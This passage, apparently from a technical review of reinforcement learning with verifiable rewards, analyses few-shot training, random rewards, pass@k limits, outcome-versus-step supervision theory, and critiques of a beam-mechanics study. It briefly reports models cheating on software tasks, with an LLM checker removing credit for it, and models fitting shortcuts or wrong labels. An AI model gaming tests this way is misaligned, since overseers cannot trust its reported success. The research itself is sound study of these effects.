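| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Both Qwen models improved by about 30 points on MATH-500 after training on eight problems. At the same training step, runs with 2,048 problems did no better on the mathematics tests. Verdicts on eight problems can't contain much information about 500 others, so the eight problems seem to have brought out abilities that the Qwen models had gained in earlier training. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize well.

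Rahman and colleagues conclude that models whose reward climbs slowly are generalizing, while models whose reward saturates quickly are memorizing answers. The comparison between Qwen and Llama fits this conclusion well. The results within the Qwen family fit it less well, because the model whose reward saturated sooner gained slightly more on MATH-500.

They also replaced some of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong labels made little difference in most cases. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama got worse in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was fitting whatever answers it was given.

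Two rewards that didn't use a verifier did worse. Rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer helped only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own output led to collapse in every setting.

Across subjects, the best predictor the researchers found of which models generalize was how varied a model's solutions were, counting only those whose reasoning supported the answer. Variety alone didn't predict generalization, since Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them more often than Qwen's did, as judged by another language model, but on science problems all the models' reasoning mostly supported their answers.

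They then tried to fix Llama before reinforcement learning. Starting from the 3-billion-parameter base model, they trained one copy on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. Next, they trained versions of both on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran GRPO with only eight problems, with 70% of the labels wrong, or with majority agreement as the reward.

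With eight problems or majority agreement, only the versions trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. Combining mathematical text with traces worked best in all three settings. Traces alone weren't enough when most labels were wrong. These results cover one small model and one subject, but they suggest that much of what RLVR achieves depends on what the model learned before RLVR began.

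### Can training take a model beyond its base?

If earlier training matters this much, RLVR may only make a model better at producing solutions it could already find. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem. If RLVR had added new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts.

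Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RLVR-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that RLVR makes correct solutions easier to find but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Models that learned from a stronger model's solutions did gain new abilities.

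With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number, so a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires the reasoning to be right. Yue and colleagues checked for guesses by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their programming results are consistent with this, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

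The idea of a hard boundary has a problem, however, because a language model gives every possible output some probability, so in principle the base model can already write any solution. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 2.5%. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, pass@256 rises to 92%. The model would appear to have learned to solve a new problem, although it had only become much more likely to write a solution it could already produce. It is therefore more useful to ask whether training makes a solution likely within a realistic number of attempts.

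Chen and colleagues argue that training on right-or-wrong rewards can raise pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but that the usual training schedule hides this. Once a model gets one of eight rollouts right on a problem, its success rate is probably around one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy onto a few outputs. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

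During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable. The newly solved problems are not very strong evidence by themselves, because the base model might have solved some of them in another 256 attempts. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight rollouts were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

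They turned this into a method that trains mostly on unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain amounts to three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point, so it prevented the narrowing but did little to extend the range of problems the model could solve.

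The model's earlier training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to snapshots from a model's initial training. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened what it already knew. But Yue and colleagues' base models often overtook the reinforcement-trained ones only after more than 32 attempts, so pass@32 may use too few attempts to reveal a reversal. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that many of the conflicting findings come from differences in how well the base model already fits the task. It cites a long training run in which the range of problems a model could solve kept growing on some difficult tasks but leveled off on others.

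### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

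Random rewards favor no output on average, so their effects should cancel out. One explanation for the gains is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random updates would then tend to strengthen the model's existing tendencies, and Qwen's tendency to write code-like solutions is a useful one. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains and attribute them to the strength of the starting model.

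A third possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorized answers. On LiveMathBench, where it found no such memorization, accuracy rose only slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this small gain to better-organized solutions. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

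Mao and colleagues found gains on arithmetic problems that they generated themselves, so memorized benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. They took two snapshots of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it moved to more selective, task-focused text. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the later snapshot, the later model gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. With rollouts from the earlier snapshot, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6.

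Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

The best runs can be misleading, though. One reached 80%, but the 16 runs in its set gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking out the best run also requires knowing which answers are correct, information the reward didn't provide. The averages do show that a model can improve at a task without any feedback on correctness. A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts taught the model how to solve the problems, unless the researchers also tried random rewards.

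### What happens with more training

Most of these experiments used small models and short runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Beam, whose name is unrelated to the beam problems, has 501 billion parameters. After a short phase of training on worked examples, its developers generated more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks using a GRPO-style method. They kept nearly one million of several million tasks, removing those on which almost all rollouts in a group succeeded or almost all failed.

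The model kept improving as reinforcement learning used more computing power, with "no sign of a plateau". On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, its pass@1 was 35% about four-fifths of the way through the run and 41% at the end. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, also rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a period when it trained on no search or browsing tasks.

The run made the text of the model's final answers more predictable but made its reasoning slightly less predictable. This is some evidence against a general collapse onto a few outputs, although the model could be wording the same few solutions differently.

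These gains came from more than programs' verdicts. The reward also favored shorter solutions, and on software and terminal tasks a language model checked passing rollouts for cheating and removed the credit for correctness when it found any. Reflection AI's results also don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who agreed that training improves pass@1. To determine whether Beam can now solve problems that were out of reach before reinforcement learning, one would have to give the earlier model hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare it with the final version.

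## Is feedback on each step needed in principle?

A model that never reaches a right answer learns nothing from right-or-wrong feedback on its answers. Feedback on each step could still teach it something, but is expensive, so theorists have tried to work out when a learner needs it.

### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one path is right. A verifier that checks only the final result accepts one of 2^20 (1,048,576) paths, so random guessing succeeds about once in a million tries. If the verifier also checks each choice as the learner makes it, the learner needs at most two tries per step, or 40 in all.

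A trained model doesn't guess at random, so this doesn't show that step feedback is indispensable. If the model makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step, it completes the whole 20-step path with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of 20 right choices | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 |
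| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |

No row has step labels, so their absence can't be the whole difficulty. It also matters how often the model samples a successful path. At 90% accuracy per step, about 65% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. At 70%, fewer than 1% do, and the groups without a success give GRPO no training signal.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this result. They study a simplified language model that writes N tokens with k options for each, and training adjusts only its last layer. Each question has exactly one correct response, and some setting of that layer prefers every correct token by a fixed margin. In the worst case, the number of verdicts the learner needs grows like k^N with outcome supervision and like N · k with step feedback. For k = 2 and N = 20, these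 are the million and the 40 above. (The full formulas also depend on the margin and the accuracy required.)

If the base model writes the correct response with probability α, the number of verdicts needed grows with 1/α instead of k^N. No method that relies on the same base model and verdicts can do much better in the worst case. Step feedback requires less of the base model, which only has to find the next correct token after a correct beginning, as even the random guesser in the 20-step task can do.

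The worst case is harsher than most real problems because the verifier in this model accepts only one exact text, while the beam checker, for example, accepts any text that ends in the right forces.

### When final results carry enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* reaches a more favorable conclusion about outcome supervision. In its main setting, the learner has a fixed collection of attempts by an existing policy, each with H steps. Every step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It searches a known set of reward functions for the one whose totals best fit the data, then trains on that function's step rewards as if they were real labels.

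Whether this works depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent what another policy would do. For each situation and choice, divide how often the other policy gets there by how often the existing policy does. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient C, so a low number means good coverage. If the true reward function is among the candidates, the error in the learner's estimate of any policy's average reward is at most proportional to

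√(H³ · C · log(number of candidates) / number of attempts).

So with good coverage, outcome supervision needs more attempts than step supervision by at most a factor that is polynomial rather than exponential in H. The difference can still be large in practice, since H³ is 8,000 for a 20-step task. With poor coverage, even learners that have step labels need a number of attempts proportional to C in the worst case.

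The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. The learner might give step 3 too much credit and step 4 too little by the same amount. The totals would still fit, but the estimates would be wrong for a policy that took only one of those steps. The proof rules out large errors of this kind as follows:

1. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation, not on the route to it.
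2. Many attempts pass through a common situation by different routes and then continue in different ways, so the data mix early routes with late ones.
3. If the error on the early part varied much between routes, some of these combinations would have badly wrong totals, and the function wouldn't fit the data.
4. The error must therefore be nearly the same for every route into a common situation. Exceptions are rare in the data, and good coverage makes them rare for the other policy too.

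This argument guarantees that the totals are correct, but not the rewards for individual steps. If the learner's estimate is off by +0.2 on every step into a situation and by −0.2 on every step out of it, the errors always cancel. The learner could then predict every policy's total reward correctly while assigning the wrong rewards to those steps.

Two ways of scoring the 20-step task show how much coverage can vary. Suppose the final score is the number of right choices. Earlier choices then don't affect the situation at step 7. Random attempts choose correctly there half the time and a perfect policy always does, so C is 2. A few hundred random attempts are enough to find the whole path, because attempts with the right choice at step 7 score one point higher on average than attempts with the wrong one.

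If the verdict is instead pass or fail, the situation must include whether every earlier choice was right. Random attempts get all 20 choices right one time in 1,048,576, while a perfect policy always does, so C is about a million. If the data come from the policy with 90% accuracy, C is about 8.

Language models are more like the pass-or-fail case. They write token by token, and the current situation is the entire text so far, so different texts never lead to the same situation. The paper notes that covering individual steps then amounts to covering complete outputs, and C can grow exponentially with their length.

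The paper also analyzes a way to derive step feedback from verdicts. A program can run many continuations from one point and measure how much a choice changes the success rate. This change is the choice's advantage. The paper proves that, if the estimates are accurate, rewarding each step by its advantage under any fixed policy leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome.

In the pass-or-fail task, a right first choice raises the 90% policy's chance of success from 12.2% to 13.5%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. Running a few dozen continuations from each choice would usually show which is right. For the random guesser, even the right choice leads to success only about twice in a million continuations, so successes are too rare to learn from, as in ordinary outcome supervision.

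### Learning from new attempts

In RLVR, the model generates new attempts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and give a method that learns from outcomes alone. The number of attempts it uses is polynomial in the number of steps and proportional to coverability, which is the best coverage coefficient that any single collection of data could achieve for all the policies under consideration.

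The method explores deliberately by acting on the most optimistic estimate of the rewards that still fits its data reasonably well, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. It also needs suitable sets of candidate functions for rewards and future rewards, and its general version requires solving a difficult optimization problem. GRPO samples from the current policy without this deliberate exploration, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

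Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a family of two-step tasks in which step feedback has an exponential advantage. If d is the number of parameters in the reward function, a learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts that grows at most like d², ignoring logarithmic factors, while a learner that sees only the total needs exponentially many in d. Learning from totals can therefore be hard even when solutions are short, because adding two rewards can lose information that the separate rewards contain.

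### How far back a verdict reaches

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many attempts it takes to tell from final results alone whether a particular step was valid. The model groups texts by meaning, so "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as the same state. In the model, the next state depends only on the current one.

Later steps reduce the difference between a right step and a wrong one, because some attempts recover from the error and some that had been right go wrong later. Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η < 1 of the difference. If the difference, measured by χ² divergence, is Δ² immediately after the step, at most η^j · Δ² is left after j more steps. A reliable test therefore needs at least roughly 1 / (η^j · Δ²) attempts.

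In the pass-or-fail task, η equals the policy's accuracy at each step. If the policy is 90% accurate, about 13.5% (0.9^19) of the signal from the first choice can remain at the end, compared with about two millionths if it guesses at random.

Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n attempts can still reveal whether a step was valid:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η).

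With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Collecting more attempts helps little, since doubling their number adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9.

Several attempts from the same starting point may help even less if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are equivalent to only five independent ones. Emadi's assumptions imply that this limit doesn't apply when a fixed policy samples each continuation independently from the same point.

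These limits apply to judging steps, which differs from learning to succeed. If a step's validity barely changes the chance of success, a learner loses little reward by ignoring it for now. But that loss can grow as the policy improves. A correct first choice gains the random guesser almost nothing, but it determines whether a policy that makes every later choice correctly will succeed.

Emadi also studies labels at every k-th step, which fall between outcome and process supervision. Each check shortens the distance information has to travel. If every step blurs the signal equally, spacing the checks evenly is best for the step that is hardest to judge. With m evenly spaced checks along H steps, the longest gap is H / (m + 1), rounded up.

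Suppose the verifier in the 20-step task reports after every fifth step whether the path is right so far. The learner can then search each stretch separately, which takes at most 4 × 2^5 = 128 tries. With checks after every tenth step, it takes at most 2,048. A few well-placed checks can therefore provide most of the benefit of checking every step.

Training also has to combine the step labels sensibly. If it adds them up, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time earns 99 points on average for a 100-step solution. But if errors are independent, only 37% of its solutions have all 100 steps right.

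### Step-by-step reasoning from final answers

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning. The task has two separate chains of n points. The model sees all the links in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and has to name the last point on the same chain. It can write other points first, and the output stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct end.

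Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer (the usual design for language models) can solve this task at every length in one step. Following the links one at a time solves it easily. But the reward doesn't require an efficient route, because Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model that keeps doubling back can also earn almost full reward.

Their main theorem covers a one-layer model trained with exact gradients, meaning that there is no randomness from sampling. The model must start with a slight preference for stepping forwards along a link rather than backwards, and with some chance of jumping to the other chain. The result then depends on the training problems:

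- If a fixed share of them start within a few steps of the end and the rest start far enough away, the model learns to step forwards almost every time. The training time grows at most like n², and the model also learns to handle starting points that it never saw in training.
- If all of them start far from the end, by at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

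In the second case, rewards are common because even a guess is right half the time, but nearly all the successes are lucky. Once the model has jumped to an unrelated point, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its success is almost no evidence of whether stepping forwards was a good idea. The model would learn almost nothing from groups of attempts, even though they would contain plenty of right and wrong answers.

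Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on systems of equations in which each variable can depend on several others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on final answers, with a small format requirement, and tested the model on problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on problems up to complexity 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. Including simple problems also helped in a control experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems failed too. In a version with a single chain of variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following an efficient step-by-step method. Qwen could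 already write out reasoning before this training, so the experiment supports the theorem's claim about training data better than its claim about where reasoning comes from.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how easy problems can make harder ones learnable. Their simplified transformer can already carry out each single operation and has to learn which one comes next. For a problem with L steps, the learning signal is proportional to

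Δ^L · (1 − Δ),

where Δ (unrelated to Emadi's Δ²) is the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. If Δ is 0.5, a 5-step problem gives a signal about 33,000 times as strong as a 20-step problem. Practice on short problems raises Δ, which strengthens the signal from longer ones. In practice Δ is also lower for longer problems, which makes the difference larger still.

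According to the theorem, the model progresses steadily when problems at each difficulty level are only a few times longer than those at the last. When the jumps are large, progress stalls for long periods between levels. Training works best at the "edge of competence", where problems are neither already solved nor out of reach. In the same theoretical setting, supervised training on each step can teach the model long problems directly, without shorter ones.

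Experiments on multiplication gave similar results. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 training steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Huang, Wen and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of lengths. When the lengths were close together, the models learned them in order of difficulty and made some progress on the hardest, but when the gaps were wide, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

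### Which assumption fails on very hard problems

The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives a useful guarantee when C is moderate. Emadi notes that in his setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps, so that guarantee becomes too weak to help. A model that almost never solves the problems it is given is in this second situation. Developers can improve coverage with easier problems or a better base model, or they can use step feedback, which requires the model to find only one good step at a time.

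Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out another reason the results are compatible. A learner may need only a moderate amount of data to learn how to score outputs, but it still has to find an output that scores well. In their worst case, that search takes exponentially many queries, even if the queries go to a learned reward model instead of the verifier. On MATH-500, they found that Qwen3-8B was generally more likely than its base model to write correct answers, but both failed completely on the hardest problems.

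Good coverage at the start may also be lost during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem for which the base model finds a best response within six tries on average. Basic policy-gradient training, on which GRPO builds, first makes the best responses extremely rare even as the average reward rises, then takes a very long time to recover. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this. They prove that, for a simplified class of models, it helps to penalize moving away from a recent version of the policy instead, and to keep updating that version.

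This example depends on partial rewards. With a binary reward on a single problem, the average reward can't rise while correct outputs become rarer. Across many problems, though, the average reward can rise while the model gets worse at some of them.

Even with perfect coverage, learning to earn reward efficiently is different from learning valid steps. Huang, Wen and colleagues assume that operations done in the wrong order almost never lead to the right final state, so a reward is good evidence that the steps were right. This assumption fails for the beam problems, where a model could learn very efficiently from verdicts but learn only the template P · x / L.

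Step feedback might not prevent that. The template is true of every training beam, so a checker that tests only whether each step is true would accept it. To favor the governing rule on those beams, the checker would have to require the moment equation.

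## Do models trained on exact rewards learn the governing rule or a template?

In experiments, some models trained on exact rewards applied a general method to new kinds of problems, while others relied on something narrower. The choice of training problems explains much of the difference. The beam study tests the question directly in an engineering subject, but its evidence that models learn a template is weaker than its conclusion suggests.

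### The beam experiment

Hage and Buehler started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They had first tried small models without this training, but those found too few right answers to improve. They froze the model's parameters and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, with about 37 million parameters in total. They predicted that if the training taught the equilibrium equations, the model would also handle unfamiliar beam layouts.

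The 189 training beams all had one load and a support at each end, and the run covered 360 examples in 45 steps.

The 24 test problems used a beam length and load size that never occurred in training. Four had the training arrangement, eight had extra loads, and twelve had one or both supports moved inwards. The researchers sampled seven outputs per problem from the base model and from nine checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

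| Measure | Base model | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.83%) |
| Pass@7 | 7 of 24 (29.17%) | 10 of 24 (41.67%) |
| At least four of seven outputs correct | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 (4.17%) |

On problems with the training arrangement, pass@7 stayed at about two of the four problems throughout training, and the model became more consistent on those two. On problems with extra loads, it kept improving until the end. On problems with moved supports, it improved for the first 80 to 120 examples and then got worse. By the end, some of its outputs on these beams still had the required layout but consisted of meaningless phrases in several languages.

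Scores on competition mathematics followed a similar course. The best checkpoint solved one more of the 40 problems on the 2023 AMC (75%, up from 72.5%) and two more of the 30 on the 2024 AIME (40%, up from 33.3%). Its score on the 2025 AIME stayed at 23.3%. Scores fell noticeably after about 200 examples and were lower still at the end.

Hage and Buehler conclude that the exact reward taught the model "procedural solution templates" instead of the equations that govern the beam.

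### What 24 problems can show

The abstract reports a 66.7% improvement in pass@1, from three problems solved to five out of 24. Hage and Buehler computed pass@1 from only the first of the seven outputs for each problem. Averaging over all seven would have used 168 verdicts instead of 24 and given a steadier estimate. At five out of 24, the standard error is about eight percentage points, as large as the improvement. Even if the trained model kept all three of the base model's successes and added two, the evidence is weak, because two chance changes would be in the same direction half the time.

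They also picked the best checkpoint using the same 24 problems. If training had taught the model nothing and every checkpoint had a 12.5% chance of solving each problem, the best of nine checkpoints would still solve five or more about 82% of the time. The figure is rough because the problems aren't equally hard. Pass@7 and consistency also improved, so some of the gain is probably real.

Much of the early gain was in layout, which earned a third of the reward. The average training reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 over the first 120 examples, and the scores for layout and correct forces rose together. These scores are linked because the checker reads only boxed answers, so a correct force outside a box gets no accuracy reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar effect in other training runs. After one pass through the data, scores on a programming test ranged from 7.3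 to 73.2, mostly because some runs had learned the response format faster than others. From the fifth pass on, the runs had similar scores.

Layout doesn't fully explain accuracy, though. On beams with extra loads, Hage and Buehler's model kept getting more accurate after its layout score had started to fall.

### Was it a template?

A model that applied the template P · x / L perfectly to each load would solve 14 of the 24 test beams (58%): all 12 with supports at the ends, and two of the 12 with moved supports, where the template gives the right answer because the arrangement is symmetrical. The best checkpoint solved five on the first attempt and ten within seven attempts, so whatever it had learned was much less reliable than the template. Hage and Buehler use "template" more loosely, for any solution procedure fitted to the training beams, which makes their claim harder to test.

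The model may have struggled with the training arrangement because it rounded its answers. Two of the four test beams have the load one third or two thirds of the way along, so the reactions are 13P/3 and 26P/3, or 4.333...P and 8.666...P. The checker's tolerance is 0.0001, so it would reject 4.33P. In training, every load was P, 2P or 3P at a multiple of 5% of the length, so every answer had at most two decimal places, and a model that always rounded to two places would have earned full reward. By the end of training, the model usually solved about half of these four problems and almost never solved the rest, as one would expect if rounding were the obstacle. Hage and Buehler report only averages for the group, so the rounding explanation remains a guess.

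Half of the 12 moved-support problems have a similar complication, because they also test something besides moved supports. In four, the only load is on an overhang, and the far support has to pull the beam down, which no training beam needed. In the other two, the reactions are repeating decimals.

The printed examples also fit the template explanation poorly. Before any training, the base model wrote both equilibrium equations for one of the test beams and solved them correctly. The best checkpoint wrote a moment equation for the same beam. The printed failure comes from the final checkpoint, on a beam with supports at 0.9L and 8.1L and a load of 13P in the middle, for which the template gives the right answer. The model took moments about the roller and correctly found 13P × 3.6L = 46.8PL. Dividing by the 7.2L between the supports would have given 6.5P. Instead, the text broke down into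 fragments such as "Be linked forever crucibles of crunch".

A few printed traces can't establish how the model usually worked, and a trace may not reflect how it reached its answer. But this failure looks like a general breakdown in the model's writing, because relying on the template wouldn't explain why the text stopped making sense.

### Why the model got worse

Hage and Buehler's training setup could explain the breakdown. They used no clipping, which would have limited each update, and no penalty for moving away from the base model. Their learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, peaked at 10⁻⁴. After about 120 examples, the model's KL divergence from the base model rose sharply while the reward stayed flat.

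In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the learning rate matters on a related task. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a written description of a steel frame and asked it to rank the stories by how far each deforms sideways. They graded the rankings with a finite-element solver, a program that calculates the deformation. They trained copies of one starting model, either with GRPO or by imitation of correct rankings, on the same problems for the same number of steps. The table shows how often the model correctly identified the story that deforms most, on frames taller than those in training. The starting model scored 66.0%.

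| Learning rate | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | – | 66.7% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 48.7% | 68.7% |

At the two higher learning rates, GRPO left the model worse than it started, and the model began to produce runaway outputs. These are single runs with a larger model and a graded reward, so they don't prove that the learning rate caused the beam model's collapse. But 10⁻⁴ was also the peak rate in the beam study. A lower rate might have avoided the late decline with the same binary reward.

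Hage and Buehler themselves provide another reason to doubt that beams were the problem. They compared their run with eight runs from the Tina project, which trained the same base model on mathematics. Those models did better on mathematics tests, but their gains didn't always last until the end of training either.

Even without the collapse, the study couldn't separate the effect of a binary reward from the effect of narrow data. No training beam had a moved support, and no comparison run varied the supports or rewarded individual steps. Hage and Buehler partly concede this when they propose training on more varied supports to find out whether the pattern comes from "limited training coverage" or from rewarding outcomes. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they attribute the templates to the reward.

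### Scheduling and subsequences

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) kept the problems fixed and changed the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two tasks, each with a known method and exactly one best solution.

In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and end times and must choose as many as possible without overlaps. The governing rule is to keep choosing the activity that ends earliest among those that still fit. In the longest increasing subsequence task, the model must find the longest series of rising values in a list, keeping their original order but skipping values where needed. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that series is 335, 452, 606. In both tasks, the model reports which items it chose and how many there are. The lists had between 5 and 16 items, and the test used lengths that didn't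 occur in training.

The simplest reward checked only the number of items. Another gave 1 only if the whole list of chosen items was right, and a third gave partial credit for a correct beginning. Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 outputs per test problem and checked whether the most common one was right. In scheduling, many outputs appeared to start by sorting the activities by end time, so they also checked whether the model had sorted them correctly.

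| Reward in activity scheduling | Number right | Chosen items right | Sorted list right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24% | 0.4% | 0.17% |
| Number of items | 68% | 34% | 0.43% |
| Exact list of items | 74% | 72% | 2.01% |
| Partial credit for the list | 75% | 71% | 1.85% |

Rewarding only the number greatly improved the schedules, although the checker did not evaluate them. Rewarding the exact list doubled that result. This reward was also binary, but a correct list is much harder to guess than a number no larger than 16.

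The subsequence task turned out differently. When rewarded only for the number, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short final answers. It got the number right more often but remained poor at identifying the items. A small bonus for writing a reasoning section kept the outputs long without fixing this. When the reward required the exact list, the model's most common list was right for 42% of problems, up from about 8%.

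Alam and Rastogi attribute much of the improvement to superficial heuristics. One of their two further pieces of evidence is that even the best-scheduling model sorted the activities correctly only 2% of the time. Sorting was its written first step, so that step can't have produced its schedules. This is good evidence that the written steps weren't the model's real method, but weaker evidence that it hadn't learned the rule, because choosing the next activity that ends earliest doesn't require a fully sorted list.

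The second is a statistical model that predicts the trained model's answers on the subsequence task from features of the list, such as its length and the results of simple shortcuts. The predictions explained between 74% and 87% of the variation in the trained models' answers, but none of the variation in the base model's. However, the features also include information from patience sorting, an algorithm that solves the task exactly, so they would also predict the answers of a model that had learned the governing rule. The result therefore shows that the answers became systematic, but not whether they came from the rule or from shortcuts.

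They also tried rewarding the sorting step by itself. The model learned to give the whole sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy on the task fell to almost zero. It recovered when they switched to the reward for the number after 10 updates, but when they switched after 30, it couldn't improve even on the training problems. This is probably because nearly all its rollouts were wrong by then, which left GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from. Combining the sorting reward with the two others restored accuracy but didn't improve sorting. Rewarding one correct step of the right method can therefore do more harm than rewarding the outcome.

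Li and colleagues found another sign that the form of the answer matters, in training by imitation. They paired the same descriptions of steel frames with different answers for models to learn. Models that learned to give the full ranking of stories identified the weak story in 86% of taller frames, compared with 25% before training. Models that learned only to say whether the frame met a safety limit did not improve at this task. These models learned from pass/fail labels rather than a pass/fail reward, but a single bit doesn't identify the weak story in either case.

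### Same reward, different problems

The opposite experiment, which keeps the reward fixed and varies the training problems, is closer to what the beam study needs. The clearest example is Pang and Wang's work on reversing string functions. They trained one model only on problems with several solutions and another on the equal mix, using the same reward for both. That reward was graded, based mostly on the share of requested solutions that were correct. They repeated the experiment with new random seeds and data, and tested both models on functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs, which neither model had seen in training.

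| Average of three runs | Several solutions only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the new functions | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Responses that work backwards through the function | 48.3% | 93.3% |

Both models scored 91–92% on the original kind of problem, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Shortening the maximum response from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also made the first model work backwards more often, as did forbidding certain digits in certain positions. Both changes make trial and error less likely to succeed.

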